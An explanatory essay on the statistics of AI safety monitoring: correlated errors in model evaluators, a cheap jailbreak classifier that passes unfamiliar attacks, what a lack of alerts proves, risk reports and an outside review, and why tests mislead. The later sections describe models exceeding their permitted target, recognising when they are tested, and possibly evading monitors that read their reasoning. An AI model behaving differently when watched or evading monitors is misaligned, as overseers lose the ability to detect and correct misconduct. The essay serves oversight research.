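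Repeated runs of the same model tend to make the same errors. In an early trial at MagicSchool, the team kept the instructions fixed but required three failed runs instead of one to flag an answer for three of its evaluators. Flags fell by about 40% on average. Those evaluators had flagged less than 2% of answers on a single run, so nearly all the false flags would have disappeared if the errors had been independent. Most of the false flags seem to have come from answers that the model misjudged repeatedly. Rohlfs and colleagues credit the new instructions with most of the overall gain in precision.

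Checks that work in different ways share fewer errors. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two classifiers for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. One counted words and word fragments, and the other was a small neural network. On familiar kinds of attack, only 23% of their errors overlapped, so each could correct many of the other's mistakes.

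To save money, the researchers used a cheap classifier first and sent only the cases it was unsure about to the neural network. This worked well for familiar attacks, but the classifier confidently passed 72% of unfamiliar ones, so those never reached the neural network. The attacks used words missing from the classifier's training data, and it treated the absence of known warning signs as evidence of safety.

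Any undecided band has this weakness. A team can partly make up for it by also sending the second check a random sample of the cases the first check confidently passed. If the team sends 1% of these cases and the second check finds five attacks, the first check has probably let through about 500.

A human reviewer can be a good second check because people and language models tend to make different mistakes. But automation bias can make the reviewer repeat the monitor's error, particularly if the reviewer reads the monitor's summary instead of the transcript.

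### What a lack of alerts proves

If a monitor stays silent, a company may conclude that nothing is wrong. How far it can do so depends on the monitor's detection rate. Let b be the base rate of misconduct, s the detection rate and N the number of independent cases. Each case has a probability of b × s of producing a true alert, so the probability of no true alerts is (1 − b × s)^N. This falls to about 5% when b × s is 3/N. With no alerts, the company can therefore be 95% confident that

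b < 3/(N × s), approximately.

The table applies this to 100,000 cases without an alert.

| Detection rate | Highest plausible base rate | Cases of misconduct that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0033% | About 3 |
| 10% | 0.03% | 30 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 300 |
| Unknown | No limit | No limit |

If a monitor raises no alerts, watching more cases lowers the upper limit on the rate of misconduct but not on the number of incidents. With a detection rate of 10%, a million cases without an alert are still compatible with about 30 incidents. The number matters more than the rate if a single incident could do catastrophic damage.

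The same arithmetic applies to any result of zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an evaluation in which an earlier model, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its permitted target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but if the evaluation had 100 cases, a true rate of up to 3% for GPT-6 Astra would still be plausible.

A monitor can also raise no alerts because it is broken. When Pramod and colleagues ran one monitor with the wrong settings, it used up its word limit on preliminary reasoning and never reached a score. Their software recorded each missing score as the lowest level of suspicion. AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.50, but an operator who watched only for alerts would have seen no sign of a problem. The fault was visible in the scores, because the monitor produced only 10 different values instead of 303. Regularly sending known bad cases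 through the monitor would also reveal such a failure.

### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes assessments of its models' safety. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company's August 2026 report covers models up to 15 July, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support the lower rating.

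The limit for zero alerts applies to such ratings too. If nobody knows how often a company's checks would reveal misconduct (s), a lack of alarming findings sets no limit on b. A company can also argue that its models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument doesn't depend on s, but it weakens as the models become more capable.

A monitor detects nothing unless someone has switched it on. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that the August report discusses an instance in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring.

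Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a rating. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR had also seen unpublished material, and it did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion. Reviewers can find the evidence for a low risk poor without believing that the risk is high.

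### How far the comparison with schools and platforms goes

The same arithmetic applies to schools and AI safety teams, but their mistakes have different consequences. A wrongly flagged student may wait months to clear her name, while a false alarm about an AI agent may take up five minutes of a reviewer's time. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the cost rule justifies a review whenever the probability of misconduct is above 0.01%. A precision of 1% would be unacceptable in a university's accusations but could be acceptable in a monitor's review queue, provided the reviewers can keep up and stay alert.

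The difference shrinks when the monitor blocks actions automatically, because each false alarm then stops someone's work. It almost disappears when the monitor looks for misuse by people. A user who loses an account because of a false flag is in much the same position as someone wrongly banned from Facebook, and a strict cap on false positives makes sense in both cases.

Serious misconduct by an AI system may also be much rarer than AI-written essays, which are so common at universities that a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can still have high precision. A company may have no real examples of such misconduct on which to measure detection. MagicSchool stopped using samples of real conversations in its benchmark partly because they contained too few failures, even ordinary ones, to be informative.

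AI companies can make up for some of this by creating test cases. They can put the same agent in the same situation thousands of times, which no university can do with a student. But test cases only measure how well a monitor detects the kinds of misconduct their designers thought to include, and success with one kind may not carry over to another, as the model trained on insecure code showed.

Unlike a thousand students, a thousand agents may all be copies of one model. If that model tends to behave badly in a way the monitor can't detect, the monitor will miss it in every copy. A million transcripts from one model are therefore not a million independent cases, so the limit of 3/(N × s) can be far too optimistic.

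Finally, the system may respond to being watched, as students do when they reword an AI draft until a detector passes it. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra can detect when someone is evaluating or monitoring it, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found its own tests less useful as a result. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that such models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to try.

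If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. If it conceals misconduct only when the stakes are real, tests will overestimate the monitor's detection rate. Both errors make the system look safer than it is, and running more of the same tests won't correct either.
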